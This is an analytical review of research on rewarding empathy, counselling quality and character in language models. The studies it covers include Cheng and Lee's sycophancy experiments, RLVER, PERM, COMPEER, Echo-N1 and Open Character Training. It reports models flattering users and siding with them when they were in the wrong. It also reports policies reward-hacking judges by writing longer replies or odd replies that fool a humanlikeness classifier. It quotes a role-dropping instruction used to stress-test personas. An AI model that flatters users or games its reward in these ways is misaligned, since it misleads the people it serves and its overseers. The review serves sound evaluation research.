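Gemini's overall figure of about 80% averages an easy test and a hard one. Nearly every evaluator can tell an empathetic reply from a terse one. When the replies are similar in length and content, agreement falls to about 50–55% on everyday messages, where empathy matters most. Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, so some of the shortfall may come from pairs that people scored about equally, and guessing could score below 50%. Newer models may do better. Still, an evaluator that performs like these two judges would guide training poorly in its later stages, when most of a policy's replies are passably empathetic and the reward has to distinguish between similar ones.

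The older warmth score agreed with people on only 12% of the comparisons with a short reply, so it nearly always preferred the short one. In a set of handwritten examples, it scored "Just OK." highest and the longest sympathetic reply lowest. A policy trained on this score could become curt.

GPT-4o wrote the main replies and was also one of the judges. This gave it no obvious advantage, since Gemini agreed with people slightly more often. An automatic check also ensured that the empathetic reply in each pair showed stronger signs of empathy. The evaluators were therefore recognising empathy as GPT-4o writes it, and they might do worse on a friend's clumsy message or a private joke that consoles only one person.

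The researchers trained the encoders on several datasets, including conversations, counselling replies and essays that people wrote in reaction to news stories. Some datasets used a 1 to 7 scale and others a 1 to 5 scale, so the researchers converted both to a range from 0 to 1. A 4 out of 7 and a 3 out of 5 both became 0.5, though raters can mean different things by the same score even on a single scale. Training one encoder to both score and rank replies made it worse at predicting human scores but not at ranking. Its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.82 to 0.69, while its agreement with the human order stayed at about 78%.

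### Preferences based on clinical principles

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) used professional standards for psychotherapists' replies to build a dataset of preference pairs in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles. Four cover empathy, relevance to the client, clarity and avoiding harmful language. The other three come from client-centred counselling and say that a reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their confidence and control over decisions, and suit their readiness to change.

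The researchers gathered 26,483 help-seeking messages from existing datasets. For each message, they drew four models from a pool of 20 and asked them to reply as psychotherapists. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the researchers averaged the scores. They kept a pair of replies only if their averages differed by at least one point, which left 34,329 pairs for training.

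Keeping only pairs of replies with a wide gap in score makes the labels more reliable but removes the hard cases. For the test set, the researchers paired the best and worst of four replies to each of 3,291 messages and kept the 2,324 pairs with a wide enough gap. For the other 29% of messages, all four replies scored within a point of each other.

Equal weights can also produce strange preferences. A reply that scores 5 on six principles and 1 on avoiding harm averages 4.43, so it would enter the dataset as better than a safe reply that scores 3 on everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case.

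To check the labels, the researchers hired two professional psychotherapists to judge 200 of the pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs, or 87%. One agreed with the dataset's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. In the study by Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of choices. Expertise may explain part of the difference, but the therapists also had written principles and saw only pairs with a wide gap, either of which would raise agreement.

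Reward models trained on this data chose the labelled reply in about 98% of test pairs, more often than either therapist did in the sample. They had therefore learned to match GPT-4o's scoring very closely, probably including the parts the therapists would dispute. Three existing reward models chose the labelled reply 58%, 69% and 87% of the time, so a good record on general preferences doesn't guarantee good judgement of counselling.

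Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy on the data and had GPT-4o compare the policy's replies with its own. GPT-4o preferred the policy's replies 87% of the time, but only 77% when the policy's prompt asked for replies of similar length, so part of the policy's advantage came from writing more. The therapists judged 200 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 82.5% of them. They also found the policy's replies less clear than GPT-4o's when there was no limit on length.

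One example shows what such comparisons can miss. A client describes months of fear that people are poisoning them and that relatives will kill them. Two replies both acknowledge the distress and ask about other symptoms. Zhang and colleagues favour the one that acknowledges the distress in more detail and invites the client more specifically to explore the fears. Neither reply suggests a psychiatric assessment, which could do more to relieve this person's suffering than better phrasing. The researchers intend the replies only as drafts for therapists to review.

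The clients themselves rated nothing. Their messages came from older datasets, so the people who wrote them never saw the replies.

GPT-4o also tended to reject replies from models developed in countries where English isn't the main language. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these developers may have put less effort into counselling skills in English. Alternatively, the principles and the judge may favour a style of counselling common in English-speaking countries. Client-centred principles stress personal autonomy, and someone who expects a counsellor to give direct advice, or expects relatives to share in a decision, might prefer a reply that scores badly on them. Researchers could test these explanations by having people in several countries judge the same replies, with enough raters in each country to separate national differences from individual ones. Shi and colleagues warn that their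 evaluators, which learned mainly from English text, may not work in other languages or cultures.

### What raters reward by mistake

Raters can honestly give a high rating to a reply that serves them badly, because it feels good to read. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied this with advice about personal conflicts, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the experiments in detail.

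The researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the average for 11 models was 47 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models responded that the poster wasn't at fault. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), a radio report on the study, describes a user who kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for fun. Some models' responses described this as hurtful, while others suggested that the user was setting a boundary.

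In one experiment, 804 people each read one of four such Reddit stories, imagined that they had written it, and then read an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or found fault with it. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated themselves and the model. The table shows how far the sycophantic group's average ratings were above or below the other group's, in percent.

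| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Training can magnify a difference in rated quality as small as 9%. In the experiment on people's own conflicts, that difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. If the groups were about equal in size and the ratings roughly normal, the standard deviation was about 1.4 points. A random rating of the sycophantic model would then be higher than a random rating of the other model about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of 0.36. Under the exponential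 formula for the best policy, a model that sided with the user half the time before training would do so 67% of the time after training with β at 0.5, and 97% of the time with β at 0.1.

The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's perspective. Based only on an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why its users were less willing to make amends. Such a reply can recognise the user's feelings well while ignoring everyone else's.

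A friendlier tone didn't change how participants judged the conflict. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that, according to Lee, the researchers also tried a more neutral delivery with the same content, and it made no difference. Removing affectionate phrases from the training data would therefore not fix this problem.

The results are weaker evidence that people like flattery than they first appear. Each participant rated only one model, so nobody chose between the two. The non-sycophantic model was instructed to treat participants as being in the wrong, which most people would rather not hear from anyone. A reply that sympathised with the user and also explained the other person's side might have scored higher than both. The researchers also measured only what participants said they intended to do straight after the conversation, and did not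 check whether they later apologised. In the experiment on real conflicts, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been right to think they owed no apology.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) found that people did not prefer more sycophantic advice in an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved participants away from their initial leanings, contrary to what the vast majority of surveyed experts had predicted. This happened even though the model flattered users and gave more reasons for the option they already favoured. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this shift.

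The two sets of results are compatible. Schwardmann measured how far AI advice moves people from where they started, while Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI advice. Both found that more sycophancy leaves people surer of their original view, but they differ on what people like. Two likely reasons are that an argument with a friend threatens a person's view of themselves in a way that most decisions don't, and that the alternative to sycophantic advice in Cheng's experiments was so harsh. If so, preference data about personal conflicts needs more protection against flattery than data about other decisions, and emotional support consists largely of conversations about such conflicts.

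Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters are most biased when they judge replies to their own messages. In Cheng's experiments, the sycophantic model's advantage in rated quality was about the same for imagined conflicts as for real ones. This gives the conjecture little support, though the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

### Suffering that no rater feels

Most of these judgements come from the model's user or from someone imagining that user. The seven counselling principles concern the client. In Cheng's experiments, the friend on the other side of the argument could be affected by the advice but didn't help rate it. Researchers could ask the friend for an opinion, but they can't ask a baby or an animal.

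A user might write that her old dog can no longer stand and that she can't bear to lose him. A reply that tells her to treasure every day they have left may comfort her and score well for empathy. A more compassionate reply would say gently that the dog may be in pain and that she should call the vet tonight. Many raters like dogs and might choose the second reply anyway. They are less likely to object when a user asks for the cheapest way to clear mice from a shed and the model recommends glue traps, on which a mouse can take many hours to die. The reply gives the user what he asked for, so a rater told to reward empathy for the user has no reason to mark it down.

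Scoring criteria can cover animals and others who can't rate replies themselves. A rubric could include whether a reply takes account of everyone whose suffering it affects, and vets or researchers in animal behaviour could judge how much a particular treatment hurts. Their expertise doesn't determine how much a mouse's pain should count against a user's convenience. People disagree about that on moral grounds, and averaging their votes only reproduces the weight those raters happened to give the mouse. Leaving animals out of the criteria is also a moral choice, because it gives them little or no weight. Developers who say they are training compassion should therefore state whose suffering they mean.

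### Possible remedies

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy to try, but telling raters to mark down bias doesn't help if they can't see it. Cheng's participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the other model. Instructions that change what raters think about seem more promising. For example, raters could read the other person's account of the conflict, or write one, before they judge the reply. Perspective may have affected how people judged the Reddit stories. Readers who judged them as outsiders blamed the writers, while participants who imagined being the writers gave higher ratings to replies that excused them. This isn't a clean comparison, because only the participants saw an AI reply.

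Expert raters may notice harm that a recipient misses, and a large developer could easily afford them. Zhang and colleagues paid each therapist $1,500, or about $60 an hour, for at least 500 judgements. At about $3 per judgement, having one therapist label all 34,329 training pairs would cost roughly $100,000. Knowing which experts to trust is harder. Therapists don't have to live with the advice they judge, and agreement between two of them on clear cases is little evidence of how therapists from different traditions would judge a close one.

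Feedback from an AI with written principles, the approach of *Constitutional AI*, is cheaper still, and outsiders can read and dispute the principles. A principle can also protect people and animals who are absent from the conversation. But principles are difficult to apply. GPT-4o's scores matched the therapists' choices 88.5% of the time on pairs with a wide gap, but its ratings matched the human order only 57% of the time on Shi and colleagues' closely matched pairs. An AI judge can also share the fault it is supposed to detect. Cheng and colleagues chose their four stories because GPT-4o had sided with the writers against the verdict on Reddit, so without a specific principle against sycophancy, GPT-4o might well have approved of the sycophantic replies.

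Checking whether people are better off later comes closest to measuring what compassion is for. It would also capture the effects of longer use. The *Science* experiments tested only brief conversations, and Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). But a single reply has a small effect on someone's life. If better advice raised the share of friends who had made up after a month from 50% to 52%, researchers would need about 10,000 people for each version of the advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waiting for outcomes is therefore far too slow for labelling tens of thousands of preference pairs.

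The advice itself can also bias later judgements. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to end a friendship may say a month later that ending it was right. Carroll and colleagues describe this problem in their model of changing preferences. Asking the former friend as well would help. Delayed outcomes are more practical for checking a finished reward model, by giving one group of users the policy trained on it and another the old policy, and following both for several months.

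## Experiments that reward empathy

Outcomes take too long to observe to be useful for training, so experiments on empathy have used judgements that take seconds, from classifiers, simulated users or LLM judges. Some experiments reward a model for matching a person's reply, others for improving a simulated person's mood or for meeting several criteria at once. The trained models generally score higher, but it is less clear how much of the improvement people would notice.

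### Matching a human reply

An early design, EmpRL, rewards a language model for showing as much empathy as a person did in reply to the same message. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, applied it to T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters. They used EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and another responds. Three classifiers rated how strongly each reply reacted with emotion, interpreted the other person's experience and explored it further, on a scale of none, weak or strong. The researchers trained these classifiers on 3,084 pairs of posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit.

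The reward is e^−L, where L is the classifiers' total loss with the human reply's three levels as the correct answers. This equals the product of the probabilities the classifiers give those levels for the policy's reply. Suppose the human reply showed a strong emotional reaction, weak interpretation and no exploration. If the classifiers give those levels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.50. A reply loses reward for showing more empathy than the human one, just as it does for showing less. The reward therefore doesn't encourage excessive sympathy, but it also can't teach the policy to improve on the human replies, such as "What sweet memories to hold on to," which one person wrote in response to a happy childhood story.

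Training with PPO raised the match with the human replies' empathy levels from 65.7 to 69.4 out of 100. The classifiers that supplied the reward also produced this score, and people ranked the models differently. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 64.8, lower than the model before PPO. But three graduate students from the research team rated its replies 4.19 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.73 for EmpRL's. In direct comparisons, they preferred ChatGPT's reply in 44 of 100 cases and EmpRL's in 10, and called the rest ties. They didn't rate T5 without the reinforcement learning, so their ratings don't measure the effect of the empathy reward.

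### Improving a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* bases its reward on a simulated user's emotions instead of a reference reply. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, plays a user with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the policy, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message. The conversation ends when the user reaches the emotional goal, when the score falls to zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so an early reply can earn reward by making a helpful later reply possible. For example, a question might uncover the real problem two turns before the user's mood improves.

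The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. Its average final score on the simulator's benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Results on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction-following changed by less than two points. In casual conversation, which the model had not practised, its score, again with simulated users, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, still well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.3.

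The best version was trained with PPO and generated written reasoning before each reply. It scored 79.2 on the benchmark. Without the reasoning step, PPO training reached 61.7, and models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you". Whether PPO works better than GRPO is less clear. GRPO scored lower on the benchmark, at 72.0, but higher on 30 test cases that the researchers followed through training, with 83.8 to PPO's 79.7.

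A more demanding simulated user made training less effective. The researchers built one that accepted the policy's approach 33% of the time instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings and needs. Policies trained with it scored 66.4 with the thinking step and 19.8 without. When tested with the demanding user, they also scored lower than policies trained with the easier one, by 44.7 to 59.6 with thinking and 25.9 to 47.7 without. The researchers suggest that a weak policy so rarely pleases a demanding user that it gets little feedback on what works. Since real people in distress are often reserved, developers may need to start training with an easier user and raise the difficulty later.

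To see what the policies had learned, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply. Praise became much more common, advice stayed rare, and the best version used "deep empathy" about eight times as often by the end of training. But the researchers counted agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life as deep empathy. A language model would have to invent such a story, and agreement can be sycophancy. The increases in praise and "deep empathy" may reflect better understanding, or just more of what people like to hear.

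### Separate scores for understanding, expression and reception

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward needs to cover both the supporter and the person being supported. It starts from psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 theory of the "empathy cycle", in which a supporter first understands someone, then expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. The policy writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply, and an LLM judge scores each stage of the cycle from 1 to 5.

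The judge scores understanding from the analysis alone. Naming the right emotion gets a 2, and a 5 requires explaining why the event matters so much to this particular person. The expression score is lower for stock phrases such as "I can understand why" and higher for a tone that fits the user. The judge scores reception from the user's point of view, so a reply that bluntly lists the user's private details gets a 1 even if it is accurate.

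The researchers convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and combine them with a harmonic mean:

empathy score = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Suppose the policy answers the user whose father moved into a care home. Its reply is well phrased and comforting, so it scores 0.9 for both expression and reception, but its analysis misses the user's guilt and scores 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.67, while the harmonic mean is 0.42. A duller reply that scores 0.6 on everything gets 0.60 either way. If GRPO sampled only these two replies, it would reinforce the first under the ordinary average and the second under the harmonic mean.

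The harmonic mean also rises most when the lowest score improves. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.12 to it, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1.0 adds less than 0.01. Either change would add 0.03 to an ordinary average.

This protection depends on the number of criteria and on where the scale starts. Under the seven counselling principles, the harmful reply with six 5s and a 1 for avoiding harm would have a harmonic mean of 3.18, still higher than the 3 for the safe reply with all 3s. If the lowest mark counted as 0 instead of 1, the harmful reply's mean would be 0. Wang and colleagues did not compare the harmonic mean with an ordinary average in training, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

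A fourth judge acts as a bystander and scores the reply from 0 to 100 for useful content, clarity, efficiency, neutrality and accuracy. Half of any shortfall from a perfect score is subtracted from the reward. If the bystander gives the comforting reply 60, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the reward drops from 0.42 to 0.22. The researchers meant this to discourage padding and flattery. The judge's instructions mention "emotional padding" and exaggeration but not flattery, so the penalty discourages flattery only indirectly. Replies longer than 768 tokens receive a further penalty.

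The reception score creates a worrying incentive. To get a 5, a reply must leave the user grateful and eager to keep talking. A reply that prompts the user to phone the care home might do more good but score lower. Carroll and colleagues describe a lonely man who became dependent on a chatbot that maximised his ratings, and rewarding replies that make users want more conversation pushes a model towards encouraging the same dependence.

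### What PERM gained

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the same small model used in *RLVER*, with GRPO on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-4o had added a persona and a fuller description of the situation to each message, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was the judge. Each training run took less than six hours on four graphics processors and cost less than $30 in judge fees. They then tested the trained model on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark in which an LLM grades how a model handles difficult social situations.

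| Training | Overall (0–100) | Depth of insight (0–20) | Warmth (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Imitating human replies | 38.2 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| RLVER | 61.8 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| General-purpose reward model | 62.3 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| PERM | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

Imitating human replies lowered the model's score by 22 points, although EmpRL based its standard of empathy on replies from the same dataset. Some of those replies may have been poor, but the judge may also score short, ordinary replies too low.

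The comparison with RLVER is uneven because Wang and colleagues tested the released model instead of retraining it on their own data. The comparison with the general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, is fairer because the policy trained against it used the same 3,000 messages. PERM beat it by 4.3 points.

Most of that lead seems to come from the understanding score, which rates the analysis. Without it, the overall result fell to 62.3, the same as with the general-purpose reward model. Removing the reception score lowered the result to 65.6, and removing the expression score lowered it only to 66.2. The printed prompt for the expression judge has the analysis where the reply should be. This may be an error only in the paper, but if the code did the same, it would help explain why the expression score mattered so little.

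Without the bystander penalty, the overall result was 64.9. Warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1, but the score for combining emotional understanding with practical guidance fell from 13.4 to 12.5. The researchers say the policy produced fawning replies that didn't solve the problem.

The test's format may have favoured PERM. In one EQ-Bench3 case, a parent wants a teenager to wash the dishes, and the model must describe what each of them is thinking and feeling before proposing an approach. PERM's policy had written such analyses during training, so it could gain points for a better analysis even if what it would say to the teenager was no better.

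Stronger models also gained less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 53.8 to 63.3, but Qwen3-4B rose only from 83.1 to 85.7. Without any empathy training, Qwen3-4B scored more than 16 points higher than the PERM-trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older and larger model.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 68 people aged 18 to 68 online. They prepared 80 scenarios, each with two replies in shuffled order. Participants judged five cases per comparison, choosing which reply better understood and cared for the user's emotions and which would better resolve the situation. On EmpatheticDialogues scenarios, PERM won 62.5% of empathy preferences against the untrained model but tied with the general-purpose reward model at 50.0%. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, PERM won 68.8% of empathy preferences against the untrained model and 66.7% against the general-purpose reward model. On these scenarios, it also won 72.2% of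 preferences against the general-purpose reward model for resolving the situation.

The reported margins of error are about 10 percentage points, but they may be too small. All these percentages are consistent with counting people in groups of 16 or 18. For example, 62.5% is 10 out of 16, and 72.2% is 13 out of 18. Two groups of each size would make 68 participants. If this is how the researchers counted, the evidence is weak, because 18 people with no real preference would split 13 to 5 or more unevenly about one time in ten. An independent rerun of PERM's recipe is relevant to whether warmth reduces accuracy, a question that separate experiments also test.

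### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the reply

PERM's judges never check whether the reply follows from the analysis, so a policy could write a perceptive analysis and then a generic reply. *COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards both, but uses a single reward model trained to judge the reasoning and the reply together. The policy identifies the user's main problem, then the user's emotional state, then a strategy for helping. Twenty trained annotators produced 11,140 labels by marking such steps as right or wrong and comparing replies written by language models with those in existing support conversations.

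In training, each of the three reasoning steps earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 if incorrect. The reply earns a point if it is at least as good as a reference and loses one otherwise. The format also earns or loses a point. Reasoning therefore determines three of the five points. If the format is correct, a poor reply after three correct steps scores 3, while a good reply after one correct step and two incorrect ones scores only 1, even though a user who sees only the reply would prefer the good one.

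Judging the steps also proved difficult. Annotators had marked 23% of the steps in the test set as wrong. GPT-4o caught only 4–11% of these errors, depending on the type of step, and the best of the trained reward models caught 36–67%. Annotators gave the quality of the reply one of four verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with them 52% of the time, and the best reward model 61%. PERM relies heavily on GPT-4o-mini to score this kind of analysis. PERM's detailed rubric may make the task easier, but some confident misreadings of the user probably still score well.

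COMPEER's replies became repetitive late in training. To counter this, the researchers divide the reward by a number that grows as a reply becomes more similar to the other samples and to the conversation so far. For long replies with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, the divisor is 1.8 × 1.5, or 2.7, which cuts a reward of 4 to about 1.5. As written, though, the formula improves a bad reply's score for being repetitive, since dividing a reward of −4 by 2.7 gives about −1.5. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

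### Single scores and written verdicts

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model with two rewards. The empathy reward is 1 if a reward model rates the reply better than a reference reply, and 0 otherwise. The humanlikeness reward is 1 if another reward model classifies the reply as written by a person.

The researchers worried that outside raters would reward the kind of empathy those raters prefer. So they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer each user's personality and needs from the conversation, write replies of varying quality for that user, and improve the weaker ones. The conversation's original annotator checked the results. Each final pair combined one of the best replies with a worse one.

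The researchers used these pairs to train two kinds of empathy reward model: the usual scalar kind, which outputs a single number, and a generative kind, which writes out its reasoning about the user before giving a verdict. The table compares them, along with two versions of the humanlikeness model. The harder test for empathy used replies from an unfamiliar model, and the one for humanlikeness used machine-written replies that had fooled earlier LLM judges.

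| Reward model | Ordinary test | Harder test | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, scalar (72 billion parameters) | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, written reasoning (32 billion) | 93.3% | 69.0% | Steady improvement |
| Humanlikeness, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural-sounding but illogical replies |
| Humanlikeness, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

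In both comparisons, choosing the reward model with higher test accuracy would have led to worse training results. The empathy figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the written verdict counted as correct only if it was correct with the two replies in either order.

The preferred replies in the scalar model's training pairs were usually longer, and the model had learned to favour length. The policy began to exploit this preference within a few steps of reinforcement learning. The ordinary test used the same kind of data as the training pairs, so a preference for length may have helped the scalar model reach 98%.

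Written reasoning may not fully explain why the other model was stable. That model also compared each reply with a reference and gave a yes or no, and both features helped the scalar model too. Reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples when the reward was the scalar model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the model's estimated probability that the reply beat a reference. Rounding that probability to yes or no delayed hacking further, perhaps because a reply that already beats the reference gains nothing by getting longer. The stable run also included the humanlikeness reward, which may have discouraged very long replies. It isn't clear whether the scalar runs included it.

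General-purpose models were poor judges of humanlikeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 42–51% of the ordinary test right. A policy trained against such a judge kept earning higher rewards by writing strange replies that fooled the judge.

The finished Echo-N1 did much better on emotional tests than Qwen3-32B, the model it started from. In 30 simulated conversations of 12 to 45 turns, one language model played the user without access to the grading criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the user's progress. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of them and the original model in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other large models did better still. On a private test of memory, consistency and common sense, however, Echo-N1 scored 35, down from the original model's 45. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score to 29 before reinforcement learning raised it again.

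On a separate set of emotional conversations, an LLM judge preferred Echo-N1 to the original model 79.9% of the time, and it preferred the original model to the fine-tuned version 64.8% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates imply that Echo-N1 should beat the fine-tuned version 88% of the time, but it won only 65.9% of the time. Giving each model a single score under this formula therefore can't reproduce the judge's preferences.

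### When similar judges train and grade

A judge model's score reflects both the quality it is supposed to measure and the judge's own biases, and training raises the score through both. Suppose training raises the training judge's score by 10 points, 2 from real empathy and 8 from the judge's biases. The score from a second judge that shares half of this bias would rise by 6. Both scores would correctly show that the policy improved but greatly overstate by how much.

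*RLVER* used DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user in both training and testing. On that test, training closed 76% of the gap between the starting score and 100. When Wang and colleagues ran EQ-Bench3, training had closed only 4% of the gap. A difference this large suggests that much of what the policy learned was how to get high scores from one particular simulator. Part of the difference may have other causes, because EQ-Bench3 tests other skills and Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

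PERM's main test came from outside the project, which makes it stronger evidence. But LLM judges supplied both the reward and the grades, and they scored many of the same qualities, including insight, warmth and a human tone. In Echo-N1, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the training pairs, wrote the reference replies and graded the trained model.

Using a judge from another developer helps, but language models learn from much of the same text and may favor similar responses. Human judges are a better check, especially since Shi and colleagues found that LLM judges agreed with people on only about half of closely matched pairs of everyday messages. These policies did less well when people judged them. People preferred ChatGPT to EmpRL, reversing the automatic ranking, and for empathy on everyday scenarios they had no overall preference between PERM and a general-purpose reward model.

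### Short exchanges and later benefit

These studies give reasonable evidence that a reward can make a small model's replies look more empathetic to LLM judges, and weaker evidence that people reading the exchange would agree. EmpRL and PERM reward a single reply, and RLVER rewards at most ten turns. Echo-N1's longer conversations were with simulated people. The participants in PERM's study read about someone else's trouble, so they could only predict which reply would resolve it.

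Improving how users feel right away doesn't show that they benefit over time, and rewarding it can work against that benefit. At the start of *RLVER*'s training, advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. The best policy's advice eventually raised the score, but the policy still gave little advice.

Suppose a user has found a lump and hopes to hear that it is probably nothing. A soothing reply might bring the emotion score to 80, and one that urges a doctor's appointment this week only to 50, for rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. If the policy started out equally likely to give either reply, the best policy with β at 0.1 would give the soothing one 95% of the time. A simulated user who valued frankness could score the second reply higher, but then the outcome would depend on which personalities the designers wrote into the simulator, not on whether the lump was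 dangerous.

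## Experiments that reward character, humour and good writing

Humour, good writing and character have no answer key either, but developers have other ways to judge them. Online audiences have already voted on millions of jokes and stories. Developers largely decide an assistant's character themselves, so they can describe it in writing instead of using raters.

### Training a character from a written description

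Companies train their models' character, as OpenAI did when it rewarded a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, but disclose little about their methods. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open implementation of character training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt each of 11 personas, including a humorous, a sycophantic and a deliberately malicious one. Two of the personas are close to compassion. The "loving" one has a deep love for all living beings and validates people's feelings, while the "flourishing" one tells hard truths and puts the flourishing of humanity first.

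The method starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The statements describe the speaker, whereas Anthropic's earlier constitutions consisted mostly of instructions for choosing the better of two responses.

The researchers then build preference pairs. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its prompt and answers in character, while the model in training answers the same prompt without the constitution. GLM's answer always counts as the preferred one, and the researchers train the model on the pairs using DPO with β at 0.1. Labelling the pairs takes little work because nobody has to compare the answers. But the model can also learn differences between GLM's writing and its own that have nothing to do with the persona.

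In the last stage, the model writes its own training material. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then train the model with SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, which contain details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

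Maiya and colleagues tested whether the character was more than a role by adding instructions to 500 prompts to make the models drop it. One such instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in line with the model's real identity. A classifier guessed from each response which of the 11 personas had produced it. Models given the persona only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal state towards a trait while it writes, kept Llama and Gemma in character well but worked poorly for Qwen. The fully trained models stayed in character most reliably on average.

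In another test, the original model gave a plain answer, the user wrote "Tell me more," and the trained model had to continue. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score on these continuations. F1 combines how many cases the classifier finds with how often it is right. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. The other rows show how often an LLM judge rated the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those of a model given a different treatment.

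| Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, preference pairs only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than with a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than with steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

GLM 4.5 Air judged coherence and had also written the preferred answers, so it may have favoured writing like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based tests may be circular and that human raters would strengthen the results.

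The tests also measure how a model talks more than what it does. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every version of Llama declined, each in its own style. A loving model that keeps its gentle tone under pressure may still fail to give unwelcome advice when someone needs it. It is also not always good for a trait to persist. Under the humorous constitution, the model is meant to be light-hearted even on serious topics, and a classifier that checks only for the persona would count a joke to a grieving user as a success.

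A further test did find a difference between the two caring personas. The researchers told each model to choose one of two traits, drawn from a list of about 150, and adopt it without saying which. GLM guessed the choice from the model's next response, and the researchers used 25,000 guesses to rate every trait. Both personas moved away from traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing one favoured ethics more and sycophancy less, while the loving one was gentler. Developers who want compassion without flattery may therefore need to ask for candour explicitly.

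Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general ability, except with the malicious persona, and most benchmark scores changed little. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one. The loving versions of Llama and Gemma had no similar drop.

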